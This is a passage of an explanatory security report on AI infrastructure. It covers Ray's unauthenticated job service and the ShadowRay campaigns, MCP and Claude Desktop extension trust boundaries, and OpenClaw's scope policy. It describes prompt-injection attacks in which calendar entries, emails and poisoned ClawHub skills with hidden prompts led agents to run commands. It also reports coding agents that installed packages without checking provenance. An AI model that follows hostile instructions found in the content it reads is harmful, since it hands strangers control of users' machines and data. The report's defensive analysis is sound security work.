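The setting may also have discouraged checking. The assistants were installing a local copy supplied by the user, so they had less reason to question its origin than if they had downloaded a package by name. They also had no network access, so they could not check public records of signatures. Shan used a single prompt for each harness and did not test other wordings. These limits make it hard to say how often assistants check provenance in everyday use. But six models, including some of the strongest available at the time, verified nothing in 2,114 trials,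 so developers should not count on a model to check provenance unprompted.

Both studies recommend moving the check into the harness. Bagmar and Saraf found that security instructions in the prompt helped only with the danger they mentioned, while an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap. *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that AI coding platforms require provenance by default wherever the registry supports it, and recommends limiting agents to approved registries and packages.

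Requiring provenance would block many impostors and would have stopped the copies that ChainDrop published with stolen tokens. It would not have stopped the malicious TanStack and keyv releases, because their provenance was genuine. Waiting to install new releases is a better defence against those, since people often discover a malicious release within hours. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now proposes a release only once it is at least three days old, unless it fixes a security flaw.

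Agents can also install versions that are too old. *YUL* (2026) examines agents that recall a version number from their training data and install it, even though a later release has fixed known vulnerabilities. No attacker has to plant anything, and the old version's provenance is still valid. *YUL* checks the versions that an agent writes into project files and in its installation commands, because some files trigger downloads later without an installation command. A harness would have to combine a check like this with a waiting period for new releases, and let urgent security fixes through sooner.

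## Ray: an AI framework built for trusted networks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines. It runs whatever code it receives, so an attacker may only need to reach it over a network. The attackers behind the malicious TanStack and keyv releases, by contrast, had to get their code into packages that developers trusted. Ray's developers tell users to keep strangers off that network, but many have not.

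### Why Ray runs any job

Training a large AI model can take more computing power than one machine has. Ray divides the work among a group of machines, called a cluster, and coordinates them. Engineers can move a program from a single machine to thousands without managing that complexity themselves, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). Anyscale develops Ray and sells a hosted version.

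A developer uses a cluster by submitting a job, which is a program for the cluster to run. Normal jobs might train a model, read a company's stored data or install other software. Ray's *Security* therefore warns that Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, a tool that hides an intruder. Anyone who can reach the dashboard or the job service can run any code on the cluster. Code can also arrive inside data, because Ray's components exchange Python objects in a format that can contain instructions.

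Ray's developers leave protection to the people who deploy and use it. Those who provide the machines must keep Ray in a "controlled, isolated network", and those who write the jobs must run only trusted code. Ray does not separate the jobs in a cluster from each other or limit what each user can do there, so teams that need such separation have to run several clusters.

### Five reported flaws and one refusal

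In November 2023 security researchers published five flaws in Ray, each of which received a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them, two before publication. For the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, the security company Bishop Fox had reported that Ray accepted jobs without checking who sent them. Anyscale refused to treat this as a vulnerability "or even a bug".

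Anyscale used one of the fixed flaws to explain its reasoning. A malformed web address could make the dashboard run code, which was clearly a mistake, but it gave an attacker no new power because anyone who could send that address could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job. Anyscale placed Ray's security boundary around the whole cluster and relied on the network to keep untrusted people out. Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, which covers only weaknesses the developer did not intend, would support this position.

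Anyscale had considered adding authentication, a check on who is making a request, but feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security. That could well happen, but the same argument would count against almost any second layer of defence. Without authentication, one firewall mistake gives a stranger control of the entire cluster. Anyscale's own hosted service had authentication. The company acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication to Ray in a future release, but gave no date.

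### What "disputed" means in a vulnerability record

The US government's National Vulnerability Database marks the fifth flaw "Disputed", which means that parties disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. The label doesn't settle the disagreement. The database's entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly controlled network environment".

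The label matters because companies use scanners to check their software against databases of known flaws. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) stores the dispute as a true-or-false value, so a scanner can filter out disputed records automatically. This filtering spares security teams some false alarms, but a team that used it would receive no warning about Ray, even if its cluster was open to the internet.

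Other scanners could still report the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in the company's scanner database, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected, and states that no solution is available. NVD's description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner that checked for just those two would miss the other affected versions.

Even an accurate alert would have given a team little information, because the danger depends on who can reach the cluster. A scanner that checks only versions would give the same warning for a well-isolated cluster and one that anybody could use.

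### The first campaign

In March 2024, researchers at Oligo Security reported that attackers were exploiting the disputed flaw, which they named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists victims in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' GPUs and copied password hashes. Oligo's researchers warned that a Ray cluster often has access to company databases and passwords for other services.

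MITRE dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but the evidence for the start date is weak. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that the first mining program the researchers noticed dates from 21 February 2024. They also found that the address had accepted connections since 5 September 2023, which suggests that an attacker could have reached the machine from then on but doesn't show when one did.

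The size of the campaign is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed internet addresses. Both figures could be right, since one address can lead to a cluster of many machines. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This is weak evidence about people who ran the free version themselves, because the hosted service already had authentication.

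Anyscale released an exposure checker the same week, but it only helped users who chose to run it. The user runs a small program on the cluster, and an outside server tries to connect to the ports (numbered network entry points) that Ray uses. This tests whether the ports can be reached from outside, which version scanners miss. Anyscale cautioned that the checker could miss a port if a firewall made it available under a different number. A warning also did not prove that Ray was the program answering, or that it would accept a stranger's job.

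### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo's researchers found different attackers exploiting the same flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) estimated in *ShadowRay 2.0* that this campaign could have been active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster, and their malware spread from one exposed cluster to others.

The attackers mainly wanted computing power. They looked for clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. They used only about 60% of the processors' capacity so the owners would be less likely to notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the mining program was using them. Several criminal groups were competing for the same machines and shut down each other's miners, and sometimes the owners' work.

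The attackers also searched for cloud credentials and kept a remote connection to one victim open for 22 hours. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), they stole data and used the hijacked clusters to flood other websites with traffic. On 5 November, GitLab took down the account that hosted their code, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When they lost that repository a week later, they opened another the same day.

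Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some reports wrongly give this as the number of compromised servers. The researchers had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the exposed servers were honeypots, decoys set up to study attackers. Others belonged to startups, research laboratories and companies running AI in the cloud, which were not necessarily compromised.

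The growth in exposure is hard to measure too. Lumelsky and Elbaz compared the 230,000 with a "few thousand" servers at the time of the first campaign, but elsewhere described the increase as tenfold, which would mean more than 20,000 at the start. In June 2026 the description of a conference talk at OWASP (2026) still gave the figure as more than 230,000 and called the campaign active and growing.

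Anyscale was right that a properly isolated cluster would have been safe from both campaigns. The exclusion failed because people ran Ray on networks that were not trusted, contrary to its main assumption. Users of the AI agent OpenClaw later did the same when they exposed it to the internet. The Ray users were partly responsible, but Anyscale knew of attacks on exposed clusters by March 2024, and Ray had no built-in authentication for another 20 months. During that time, its safety depended on every user configuring a network correctly, with only documentation and an optional checker to help them.

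### How a web page could reach a developer's laptop

Developers often run Ray on their own computers to test a program before moving it to a cluster. CVE-2025-62593 showed that accepting connections only from the same computer does not meet Ray's requirement for a controlled network. The developer's browser is also on that computer, and it runs code from the websites the developer visits.

Ray's developers had anticipated this and made Ray reject any request identified as coming from a browser, assuming that this identification would be accurate. However, web standards let a page's script change it. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that Firefox and Safari follow this standard but Chrome does not, so the attack was not practical through Chrome.

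Browsers also separate websites from one another, which should have stopped a hostile page from controlling Ray. The researchers who found the flaw got past this separation with DNS rebinding. A browser tells websites apart partly by name, and the owner of a name decides which machine it refers to. If the attacker changes the name to refer to the developer's own computer, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site. A developer only had to visit a malicious page or see a malicious advertisement for the attacker to run commands on the developer's computer. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that attackers could use the flaw against other Ray installations on a nearby network.

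Anyscale treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to act. The listing confirms that attacks occurred, but not how common they were. Anyone who had updated Ray in the previous eight months was already safe from this flaw.

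The new browser checks were incomplete, though. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) reports that the dashboard in versions up to 2.53.0 blocked web pages' requests to create or change things, but not their requests to delete them. A page that could reach the dashboard could therefore delete jobs or shut down a running AI service. Version 2.54.0 fixed this.

Anyscale's different responses to CVE-2023-48022 and CVE-2025-62593 are consistent. The owner of an exposed cluster had ignored the instructions to keep Ray on a trusted network, while a developer who ran Ray only on a laptop could reasonably think they had followed them. Ray trusted requests from the developer's own computer, but a program on that computer can send requests on an outsider's behalf. Designers of MCP tools and desktop extensions similarly assume that local programs can be trusted.

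### From optional to default authentication

Version 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, which requires each request to include a shared secret token. This protects a cluster even if its owner has exposed it by mistake, because a stranger does not have the token. It also stops the browser attack, because a page from another site cannot read or guess the token.

Ray shipped with token authentication switched off, although Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced it as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classifies the shipped default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Token authentication was still optional in August 2026, when Saglam wrote about the attacks through browsers.

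Whether authentication is on by default now depends on the version:

| Ray version | Built-in authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None |
| From 2.52.0 | Available, but off by default |
| From 2.59 | On by default for local clusters, with an exception |
| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

The exception in version 2.59 is that if users start a cluster by hand without creating a token, it runs without authentication and Ray only logs a warning. Under the rules for version 2.61, Ray does not start such a cluster unless the user has explicitly turned authentication off. This is a better default because users who forget to create a token get an error message rather than an open cluster. Owners of older installations still have to upgrade, or turn authentication on if their version supports it.

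Ray's developers openly state that its authentication has limits. All users of a cluster share one token that never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the user adds encryption. The developers also assume that a developer's machine has only one user or that all its users trust each other. They still require a controlled network, so Anyscale has kept its original boundary and added authentication as a second defence inside it.

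Some platform providers now supply more of the isolation that Ray's developers left to them. Red Hat builds a controlled network for Ray into its OpenShift AI platform, so customers get network isolation by default. Google's cloud service addresses the lack of separation within a cluster. *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) describes combining Ray with gVisor, which confines programs to sandboxes, and starting up to 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds.

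## MCP and desktop extensions: trusting local tools

Like Ray, which accepted requests from the developer's own computer, MCP places a lot of trust in programs on the user's machine. MCP is the standard that connects AI agents to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In early 2026, two security companies reported ways for outsiders to exploit MCP's trust in local programs, and Anthropic declined to change its design in response to either report.

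### How an agent starts a local tool

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a calendar or editing files. The user's application, such as Claude Desktop, contains a client that connects to the server. Some servers run on remote machines, and the client reaches them over the web. For local servers, the specification describes a method called stdio, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line.

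The client needs a command that specifies which program to start and with what settings. The program normally gets the same permissions as the client, so it can usually do anything the user can do. A calendar tool started this way could also read the user's documents, unless someone restricts its access.

Stdio is safer than the alternative in one respect, because a server that uses it does not have to listen on a network port. A hostile web page therefore cannot reach the server the way pages reached Ray. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the server to the client alone.

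However, stdio does not protect the client and the server from each other, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explicitly excludes this protection. The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already run any code because someone has started it, and that a malicious client already controls the server it started. They therefore reject reports of flaws that only let one crash or stall the other, but accept reports of flaws that an attacker can reach remotely or use to escape from a sandbox. The stdio software "is not a sandbox", so anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions has to enforce the limits themselves.

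This makes the user's consent the main protection, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires that consent but cannot enforce it. With one-click installation, a client could also run an embedded command without showing it to the user, a gap in the specification that a Model Context Protocol proposal pointed out. The official guidance now requires the client to show the full command, warn that it runs code on the user's system and wait for approval, but only recommends a sandbox. A user who reads the command learns which program will start, but may learn little about what that program will do later.

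### The calendar entry

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes how text in a calendar entry could lead to code running on the user's machine.

LayerX researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to an extension that can run commands. They asked Claude to check their latest events and take care of them. One event contained undisguised instructions that involved running code, and Claude used the extension to follow them. LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared.

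Neither tool was malicious or faulty. The calendar tool returned the text of an event, and the other tool ran a command, as each was built to do. LayerX objected that nothing stopped Claude from passing text from a low-risk source to a tool that could do almost anything. LayerX also contrasted these extensions with Chrome's, which run inside the browser's sandbox.

Anthropic told LayerX that the problem "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company called Claude Desktop's MCP support a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to run and what to permit, and Anthropic advised them to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running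 with full system privileges* (2026) reported that Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez argued that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing controls.

Anthropic also pointed out that a victim must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX's report emphasised the missing prompt but did not mention this earlier permission. The security vendor Geordie AI added that a default installation of Claude Desktop cannot run code.

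Martinez acknowledged that prompt injection affects all language models and said that Anthropic was working on it. But the company declined to treat this instance as a flaw in its product, much as browser makers decline to treat malware on the user's machine as a flaw in the browser.

Outside experts disagreed about whether that was reasonable. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that agents exist to chain actions together, so companies should control which extensions their employees install. He also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code but released the extensions without one.

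Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, said that AI products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity asked for permission when a task went beyond the user's instructions. This suggests that Anthropic could have added a check without giving up agents. But a colleague of Paz's noted that most competing agents work inside a browser, which gives them less access to the computer, so the comparison is uneven.

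### Whether consent to each tool covers the combination

Anthropic's comparison with third-party software works well for a malicious server. Installing one is the same mistake as installing any other malicious program, and no protocol can easily undo it. The comparison works less well for two legitimate tools used together. Text from an ordinary calendar does not reach an ordinary command-line program unless the user copies it there. But Claude can move the text without being told to, and a stranger may have written it.

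MCP's maintainers made a similar point a month after LayerX's report. In a post about how servers label their tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) cited a demonstration with a calendar and a code-running tool, and called the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". The post draws on the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together allow data theft:

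- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

A tool that searches email may be fairly safe if the agent has no other tools. It becomes dangerous if a stranger's message can get the agent to search for a password and another tool can send the result. The maintainers noted that an agent with unrestricted access to the command line is at risk no matter how it got that access. MCP makes dangerous combinations easier to assemble, because people routinely use tools from several servers in one session.

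The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools, information can pass directly from one tool to another in

*n* × (*n* − 1)

ways. Someone who has approved 20 tools has made 20 decisions, but there are 380 such routes, and longer chains add more. Nobody could review them one at a time. Most are harmless, though, so an application could ask about only the risky ones if it knew which tools read outsiders' text, which read private data and which can run code or send data out.

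MCP servers can already provide some of this information through labels called annotations, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data and whether it deals with the outside world. Under the specification, an unlabeled tool gets the worst-case values, but applications vary in how strictly they follow this. A malicious server can also label a destructive tool as read-only, so applications must not rely on labels from untrusted servers. Each label also describes only one tool, while the danger depends on what else is in the session.

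The Model Context Protocol maintainers listed five open proposals for further labels, including one on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI staff. The project's list still showed that proposal as a draft in July. An application could use such labels to treat a session as tainted once the agent had read untrusted text, and require approval for risky actions from then on. In practice, the maintainers wrote, most applications assume that a user who installs a server trusts it.

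If the agent had asked before every action, a user in LayerX's scenario could have refused. But someone who sees only a command may not realise that a stranger's calendar entry prompted it. In March the maintainers knew of no MCP application that showed annotations in its approval prompts. They also reported that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

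Anthropic's best argument is that the user had allowed a powerful tool to run without prompts. A software developer who does that probably knows it is risky. But the developer has agreed to let Claude choose commands, not to let anyone who can add a calendar event choose them. Users who consent to two tools separately have not given informed consent to the combination unless they understand what the agent may pass between them. The specification's wording encourages people to consider each tool separately, since it says users should understand "what each tool does" before they authorise it.

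"Local development tool" suggests an expert user who can judge these risks, but one-click installation and calendar management appeal to a much wider group. Anthropic's exclusion is easier to defend for experts than for that wider group.

### The command that starts a server

The second dispute concerned an earlier step, the command that launches a local server. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) are code libraries that developers use to add MCP to their products. An application gives the SDK this command, and the SDK runs it. This is normal when the command comes from the computer's owner, but dangerous if the application lets an outsider write or change it.

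OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) describes four ways this could happen. Some AI frameworks let people configure servers through a web page, sometimes without logging in. Other products tried to restrict the commands, but OX found ways around the restrictions. In some programming tools, prompt injection could change the configuration. Attackers could also place a malicious entry in a registry, an online directory where people find MCP servers. Nine of the 11 registries that OX tried accepted its test entry.

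OX said it had run commands on six live platforms. It called the programming tools Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI vulnerable. The attack worked without any action from the user only in Windsurf, so users of the other tools had some chance to stop it.

OX's report gave the following status for ten products:

| Status in OX's report | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
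| Reported to the developers | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay Framework, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
| Warning | Upsonic |

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol's architecture. Anthropic considered stdio's way of running commands a secure default and held developers responsible for checking any input they passed to it. MCP's official guidance similarly states that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable". But it also warns about designs in which a separate proxy program launches servers, because an attacker who compromises the web page in front of the proxy may be able to take over the computer.

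### What a protocol can fix

Anthropic is right that the SDK lacks some of the information it would need, because it can't determine whether the computer's owner or a stranger wrote the command it receives. The application has more information about where the command came from, and the developers of three products on OX's list fixed their own software.

OX proposed that the SDKs either run only commands on an approved list or start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares them. It said that either change would instantly protect every project that uses the SDKs, but developers would first have to install the new version, and some would need to rewrite features that depend on the old behaviour. An approved list can also fail if a program on it can be made to run something else. OX had found this weakness in Upsonic, where an attacker could get around the list through the settings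 passed to an approved program. A manifest is useful only if outsiders can't edit it.

The SDKs' maintainers could still make the mistake harder to commit, for instance by having the SDKs refuse any command that was not fixed in advance unless the developer had explicitly allowed it. Some developers would allow everything, but others would realize they had been about to let strangers run programs. OX said it had made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. When that many teams may be making related mistakes, a documentation warning is probably not enough. Ray's developers eventually changed a default after a similar dispute.

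Anthropic's argument about consent is also weaker here than in the calendar case. Someone who installs an extension on a laptop has at least chosen to do so, but the operator of a public web service may never have agreed to let visitors start programs, and may not know that the service uses MCP in this way. Responsibility then falls on the application's developer, who must know about the danger for consent to be of any use.

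### What the researchers' figures measure

OX reported more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but the report does not explain how OX counted or estimated any of these. OX's own pages are also inconsistent. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has 150 million in its title but 50 million in its findings, and "up to 200,000" instances, a maximum, have become "200K+ exposed servers", a minimum.

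Download counts are a poor measure of risk. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly SDK downloads had quadrupled by July since the start of the year. But automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these counts do not show how many installations exist. Many installations may also run only commands that their owners chose.

The figure of 7,000 accessible servers is more informative, since an outsider can at least connect to them. They are 3.5% of the 200,000 instances, if both figures are right. But an accessible server is not always vulnerable. The first kind of attack also needs an interface through which a visitor can influence the command, so OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* seems too broad when it says that any public server with a publicly facing interface is open to this attack.

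LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but did not say how many people had connected a calendar, installed a tool that runs code and switched off the prompts. That number could be much smaller. Paz assigned the severity score of 10 out of 10, so it is LayerX's own assessment and does not corroborate the report.

Such numbers can become more alarming as others repeat them. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says attackers could compromise more than 10,000 users' systems. The entry's summary does not mention that a user must have enabled a particular combination of tools.

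Both reports are good evidence that the attacks can work. OX's report is stronger evidence because OX ran commands on live platforms, while LayerX demonstrated its attack in a setting it had arranged. Neither company identified a victim, whereas the researchers who studied Ray found mining programs on other people's machines. The MCP figures measure possible exposure rather than actual harm. Developers still have good reason to fix a demonstrated flaw before it hurts anyone.

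### Changes during 2026

Official guidance increasingly recognised the problem. In March, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a white paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), listed "Trust Boundary and Privilege Design Failures" as a separate category of threat. The MCP project also has a Security Interest Group, which is responsible for a shared threat model. The group's remit includes how to isolate stdio servers and check the software that a client launches. It also includes tools that change after a user has approved them, which is another limit of one-time consent. The group leaves instructions for securing individual products to the companies that make them.

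The protocol changed less in this area. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences between the July specification and the previous one. Several changes strengthen how clients log in to servers. For example, a client must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. The list includes nothing about consent to local servers or how clients launch them, so the July revision did not settle either dispute.

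The July version also redesigned how a server asks the user for something during a task, such as a confirmation. The developer of a code-running tool could use this to ask before each command, and the Model Context Protocol announcement quotes a database company that plans to ask users before deleting data. But each tool's developer decides whether to ask for confirmation, and a tool may be unable to detect that a command came from a calendar entry.

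Anthropic's July announcement describes a change in who gives consent but mentions no new sandbox for desktop extensions. Administrators can now approve a connection to an MCP server once for a whole organisation, and employees have it from their first login. This may improve security, because an administrator can often judge a server better than an employee can. But it does not fit well with Anthropic's argument that users choose their own tools. An employee might start with a company calendar that an administrator connected, then add a tool that runs code, without either person having approved the combination.

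## OpenClaw: an agent with a published out-of-scope list

Anthropic defended its desktop extensions by pointing out that users choose which tools to install. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, leave even more to the user, but they publish a list of what they consider out of scope. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. By late August 2026, its repository had about 388,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

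OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. People use it to send emails, manage calendars and check in for flights, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports. It can also run commands, and owners can extend it with skills, which are add-ons shared on a marketplace called ClawHub.

### One trusted operator

Messages reach the agent through a program called the gateway. Under OpenClaw's security policy, anyone who can log in to the gateway is a trusted operator. The developers recommend one user per machine, with one gateway for that user. OpenClaw does not try to protect operators from each other. If a whole Slack workspace can message one agent, every member can make it do anything its permissions allow.

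This makes sense for a personal assistant, because owners have no reason to attack their own agents. But the agent also reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The developers therefore state that the model is "not a trusted principal" and tell users to assume that hostile text can manipulate it. They rely for protection on the ordinary software around the model, such as login checks, limits on tools, approval before commands run, and a sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argued for a similar division between an untrusted model and the software that protects against its mistakes.

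Owners have to turn on some of these protections, including the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that the agent runs commands on the owner's computer without asking first, and describes this as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. OpenClaw's built-in security audit warns about this setting, but the security guide says the warning does not prove a bug.

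### How the list changed

The policy is a file in OpenClaw's repository, and copies of the repository preserve earlier versions. The developers added an "Out of Scope" heading on 30 January 2026, according to the file's line-by-line history. In the version of 8 February, the list under it had three entries:

- public internet exposure
- using OpenClaw in ways that the documentation recommends against
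- prompt injection attacks

None of them came with a reason or a condition. The list then grew:

| Version of the policy | Entries | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 3 | Excluded |
| Release 2026.2.15 | 3 | Excluded |
| Release 2026.2.21 | 4 | Excluded |
| A later version | 8 | Excluded unless the attack also gets past another protection |
| A still later version | 10 | The same |

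By release 2026.2.15, the developers required more from people who reported flaws but had not changed the out-of-scope list. In release 2026.2.21, they added to the list deployments where people who do not trust each other share a gateway. They added the condition on prompt injection soon afterwards, and VPNCentral's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* described it in March.

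Several of the newer entries include a reason. For example, the developers reject reports that a setting with "dangerous" in its name weakens security, because an owner who turns it on knowingly accepts the risk. They also exclude crashes that depend on an owner's own settings, but add that they may fix these anyway. These explanations make the list more useful than the early one, because a researcher can tell what would change the developers' decision. The list is still easy to misread, because the ten-entry version includes the unqualified statement "prompt injection is out of scope" in its section on false positives, next to the condition.

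The condition also covers less than it seems to. Suppose a hostile email persuades the agent to run a command that sends the owner's files to a stranger. If the owner had turned on the sandbox and the command escaped from it, the developers would accept the report. With the default settings, there is no sandbox to escape and no approval step to bypass, so the same theft would probably not count. The tenth entry makes this nearly explicit by excluding reports whose only claim is that commands ran on the owner's machine while the sandbox was off. This is a reasonable way to sort reports, since the developers can repair a sandbox but can't fix a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions, but it leaves fewer attacks in scope for owners who run the agent without these protections.

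The condition did make a difference where a protection existed. OpenClaw had a filter to stop the agent from making dangerous changes to the gateway's settings, but it let too much through. In the advisory, which OSV (2026) reproduces, the developers rated the flaw high severity even though only the owner could reach the affected function. Their reason was that the model is not trusted and the filter was the boundary between the model and the owner. They replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. Under February's one-line exclusion, they could have dismissed an attack that exploited this flaw through prompt injection.

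### "Nothing is out of scope"

The developers also wrote a separate threat model, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), which they last updated on 4 February. Under "Out of Scope", they wrote that nothing was explicitly out of scope. Four days later, they added a threat model to the repository and updated the security policy in the same change, leaving prompt injection on the policy's list of exclusions.

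The policy lists which reports are out of scope, whereas the threat model covers what could harm OpenClaw's users, so the two documents are consistent. In the threat model, the developers rated the remaining risk from direct prompt injection "critical" because OpenClaw could detect some attempts but did not block them. They already knew that a hostile message could manipulate the model, so another report saying so would have taught them little. Microsoft sorts reports about Windows in a similar way.

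OpenClaw's developers use the phrase in yet another sense on their trust page. They repeat that "Nothing is out of scope" for their security programme, meaning that they intend to review every component of the project, from the phone apps to ClawHub.

A reader might wrongly conclude from the trust page alone that OpenClaw protects users from prompt injection, or from the policy alone that the developers did not take it seriously. The current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, refers readers to the policy for the scope of reports and gives prompt injection as an example of an exclusion. It still puts direct injection in the highest priority group, along with malicious skills and credential theft. This reference to the policy should prevent some of the confusion, at least for people who read threat models.

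The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) in February that OpenClaw's developers were trying to keep users alert, but that average users were unlikely to fully understand its security problems.

### Exposed gateways

MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases on 9 February. In the first, from 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The researcher could obtain credentials for connected services from the agent's settings, and also gained full control of the agent's container, the isolated environment where it ran, by prompting it through its chat window.

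Counts of exposed installations vary widely. A tutorial from Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, says security researchers found more than 270,000 in early 2026, all without authentication. That is at least 270 times the figure in MITRE's report. OpenClaw was spreading quickly, so the number could have risen a lot after January. But the tutorial does not explain how the researchers counted, and the claim that none of the installations had authentication is doubtful, since OpenClaw's trust page lists a required login among the defaults. As with the exposed Ray servers, an installation that responds to a connection may still deny access to unauthorized users.

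By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so an owner normally has to change something to expose it, but this can happen by accident. OpenClaw gives local connections extra trust, and a proxy (a program that relays traffic) running on the same computer can make a stranger's connection look local. The gateway now checks for signs of a proxy before it treats a connection as local. It will still run on a public address, and the audit only reports the danger, whereas Ray's latest rules prevent a cluster from starting without authentication.

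The developers had good reason to exclude public exposure, and they did so in the first version of the list. The exclusion failed mainly because owners didn't know about it or ignored it.

Another of MITRE's cases shows that the gateway could be attacked even when it was kept local. On 1 February a researcher demonstrated that an owner who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the computer within milliseconds. The linked page reached the local gateway through the owner's browser, as in the attack on developers' copies of Ray. It could then turn off confirmation requests, escape the sandbox and run commands. None of the three exclusions covered this attack, and it received a CVE number.

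### Malicious skills

The exclusion for use that goes against the documentation is the hardest to apply, because its meaning changes whenever someone edits the documentation. It is also unclear whether it covers malicious skills. The developers tell owners to treat skills as trusted code, so someone who installs a stranger's skill without checking it has arguably ignored their advice. But the developers also run ClawHub, the marketplace that offers the skill, and include it in their security programme.

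OpenClaw's developers knew in February that screening on ClawHub, its skill marketplace, was weak. ClawHub searched each skill's name, summary and other descriptive details for suspicious words or links, but did not examine the skill's code. The developers described this check as "easily bypassed" in their threat model, and also noted that an installed skill ran with all of the agent's privileges.

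Researchers had already demonstrated the danger on 26 January with a poisoned skill. They exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The skill contained a hidden prompt that led the agent to run code, so it did not need to exploit a flaw in the owner's computer. The attack was both a prompt injection and a supply-chain attack, and either exclusion could have put a report of it out of scope.

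Criminals used the marketplace too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported on 25 June that the malicious skills included two infostealers for Macs. The report is better evidence of real attacks than MITRE's four cases, which all came from researchers, but it does not show how many people installed the skills or lost anything. As with the npm worms, the attackers relied on people's trust in a shared source of software. A warning in OpenClaw's documentation was unlikely to reach everyone who browsed ClawHub.

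### Prompt injection and the agent's memory

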